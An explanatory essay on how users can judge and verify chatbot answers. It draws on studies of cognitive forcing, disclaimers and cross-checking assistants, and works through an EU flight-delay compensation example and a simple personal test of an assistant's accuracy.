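In medicine, checklists and pauses make doctors reconsider a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this idea to AI advice. In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation at once. The others had to either decide before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

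When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time. The delays and extra steps cut this to 48%, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals.

Across all the meals, however, the two groups did equally well, at 56% and 57%. Since a quarter of the AI's advice was wrong, these figures imply that the extra steps lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, that loss would outweigh the gain on meals where it was wrong. People also found the versions with extra steps more complex, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited more from them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the method to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much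 disruption can reduce performance and trust.

When users already know a little about a subject, they can decide what they think before reading the assistant's answer, and check further if the answer differs from their own view.

### Standing disclaimers

Warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appear under every answer, so users can't use them to tell which answers are wrong. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the experiments and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as readily with the warning as without it. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail looked more promising, and improved how people relied on it in three kinds of task.

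*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports the best result for a general disclaimer. In the study, 400 people answered questions before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. It tested three remedies: reminding people to verify the advice, highlighting uncertain words, and leaving the reader to work out the final answer. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed. None of the three significantly improved people's final scores. Participants saw the reminder only a few times, and people who see it every day may stop noticing it.

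Moving the warning probably doesn't solve this. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small study by a high school student, found no significant difference between disclaimers at the top, at the bottom and in bold. Some of the 52 participants took the warning as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. But the measure was poor, because people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.1 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer.

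### A procedure for checking an answer

Pilots and factory operators often have no time to check a machine's advice before acting. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can usually look up a fact or ask again within moments. None of these experiments tested the following steps together, and the evidence is better for some steps than for others.

Start by asking what a wrong answer would cost and how easy it would be to check:

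| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake costs little | Use the answer, and check if curious | Use it as a suggestion, but don't repeat it as fact |
| A mistake costs a lot | Check before acting | Ask a professional, or put off anything irreversible |

The main reason to focus checking on high-stakes answers is that checking everything takes too long. People don't seem to do this consistently. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 95% said they verify answers some of the time, but only 39% named high stakes as a reason.

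If an answer needs checking and has a link, users can open the link and search the page for the specific claim, such as the sum or the date. A page on the right subject is not enough, because Fan and colleagues found that models with web search often cite real pages that don't support the claim. It also helps to check when the page was last updated and which country it covers.

People can check an answer by asking the question again in a new chat, without mentioning the first answer. In the old chat, the model's reply is based partly on its earlier answers, so it may build on a mistake. Asking "are you sure?" is a poor substitute because models often change their answers when challenged, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues note. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, while a match is some reassurance, though both can be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer obscure questions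 twice without web search, about 53% of its single answers were right, not counting questions it declined to answer, compared with 75% of the answers it gave both times.

Asking another company's assistant is a better test, but how much better depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets 10 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one question, so at most about 1% of the answers they agree on will be false. But if both give the same six wrong answers because they relied on the same outdated web page, they will agree on those six and on about 86 right answers. About 6.5% of their shared answers will then be false, which is only a little better than the 10% error rate of either assistant alone.

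Assistants share errors because they learn from much of the same text and find the same pages when they search. Three of them gave the same outdated name for the Pope in the broadcasters' test, and most of the models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same spatial puzzle. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people did no better on the questions where they consulted more AI tools. Two assistants may agree only because they found the same page, so their agreement is less informative than a disagreement, which shows that something needs checking.

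Users are better off checking dates, sums, doses and legal rules with the responsible source, such as the election office, the tax authority, the regulator, a pharmacist or the medicine's leaflet. These details change or differ from place to place, and outside tests of voting questions and public services found many of the errors there. If the official page is hard to follow, users can paste it into the assistant and ask it to explain the part that covers their case. Models are generally better at reporting the contents of a document they are given than at recalling a rule, but it is still worth comparing the important sentence with the original.

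### An example: claiming for a late flight

Suppose a passenger flew from Lisbon to Vienna in July 2025 and arrived three hours and twenty minutes late. The airline blames a technical fault and refuses to pay compensation. The passenger asks an assistant, which replies that EU rules entitle them to €600 even if an ordinary technical fault caused the delay, and links to the EU's page on air passenger rights.

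The answer is worth checking because a mistake could cost hundreds of euros and the rules are public. The passenger opens the link and looks for "€600". According to the page, the amount depends on distance, and €600 is for long flights outside the EU. Although the source is good, it doesn't support the €600 figure, because Lisbon to Vienna is about 2,300 kilometres and the compensation for that distance is €400.

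In a new chat, the passenger gives the route, the date and the delay, and asks what is due. This time the assistant answers €400. A different company's assistant says nothing is due, because the delay has to be at least four hours. Two assistants that relied on the same news story might both have said nothing was due, and the passenger might have given up.

The passenger goes back to official sources to settle the disagreement. In June 2025, EU governments had backed a proposal to raise the threshold to four hours for flights like this one, but it was not in force in July. The three-hour threshold comes from a 2009 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. The text of the 2004 regulation provides compensation only for cancelled flights and for passengers denied boarding, so someone who read only the regulation could reach the wrong conclusion. The official guidance is the better place to look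 because it takes court rulings into account. It also confirms that most technical faults don't excuse the airline.

The passenger can now write to the airline to claim €400, giving the flight number, the arrival time and a link to the guidance. They still don't know whether the fault was one of the rare kinds that excuse an airline, such as a hidden manufacturing defect. No assistant can find that out from public pages, so the letter should ask the airline to explain the cause. Someone with a more recent flight would also need to check whether the threshold has since changed.

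### A personal test

Someone who uses an assistant often can keep a list of 20 to 50 questions with known answers and try it on each new model. The best questions are those the person has already had to look up, because they reflect what that person asks. Each entry should include the answer, the official source and the date. The list should have a few questions whose answers changed recently, a few that contain a false detail, and one or two about something that doesn't exist.

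Users can test an assistant by asking each question in a new chat, with the same settings each time and the assistant's memory turned off, and recording whether the answer was right, wrong or a refusal. They can also ask for a confidence percentage to see whether wrong answers get lower figures than right ones. It's better to keep the correct answers out of the chat, since the company may train on conversations, and to replace any question whose answer has gone out of date.

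So small a test can find a serious weakness or a large improvement, but little else:

| Result on 40 questions | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| No errors | The error rate on such questions is probably below about 7.5% |
| 4 errors | The error rate could be anything from about 3% to 24% |
| New model corrects 6 of the old one's errors and makes no new ones | It is probably better on such questions |
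| New model corrects 5 and makes 2 new ones | The difference could easily be chance |

A user who asks both models the same questions can count only those where the result changed. If the models were equally good, each change would be as likely to be for the better as for the worse. The chance of six changes all going the same way would be about 3% (2 × ½⁶), and the chance for five would be about 6%. If one question gets worse, at least eight must get better to keep the chance below 5%.

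The test can help find patterns in an assistant's errors, though it can't confirm a vendor's claim of, say, 30% fewer errors. For example, an assistant might be right about cooking and history but get four of ten questions about local rules wrong. Its user would then know to check its answers about local rules. In the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, targeted information like this did better than general warnings.

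### Should users have to do this?

A strong objection to asking users to check answers is that it makes them do the company's work. If a million people each spend five minutes checking the same false answer, that adds up to over 83,000 hours, while the company could correct it once for everyone. Checking also suits people who have time, read well and enjoy mental effort, and is hardest for those who can't easily ask a doctor or a lawyer.

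Courts have not put the whole burden on users. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The chatbot was describing the airline's own policy, so the case doesn't settle who is responsible when a general-purpose assistant misstates a law. But courts have punished lawyers who filed citations invented by AI tools, holding that the lawyers were responsible for checking them.

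Better models would remove much of the burden on users, but not all of it. In a study by Bean and colleagues that the review describes, members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do. They were right less often than the models alone, and no more often than people using their usual resources, so some of the errors came from how people and models interacted. A company also can't know whether a user asking about a drug dose is solving a crossword or treating a child.

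Companies could still make checking much quicker. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see the relevant source passage beside the claim it supports, so they could compare the two without leaving the chat. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, where more people might open them. Neither study tested whether these changes would help people reject more wrong answers, but a company with over a billion users could test that in a few days.
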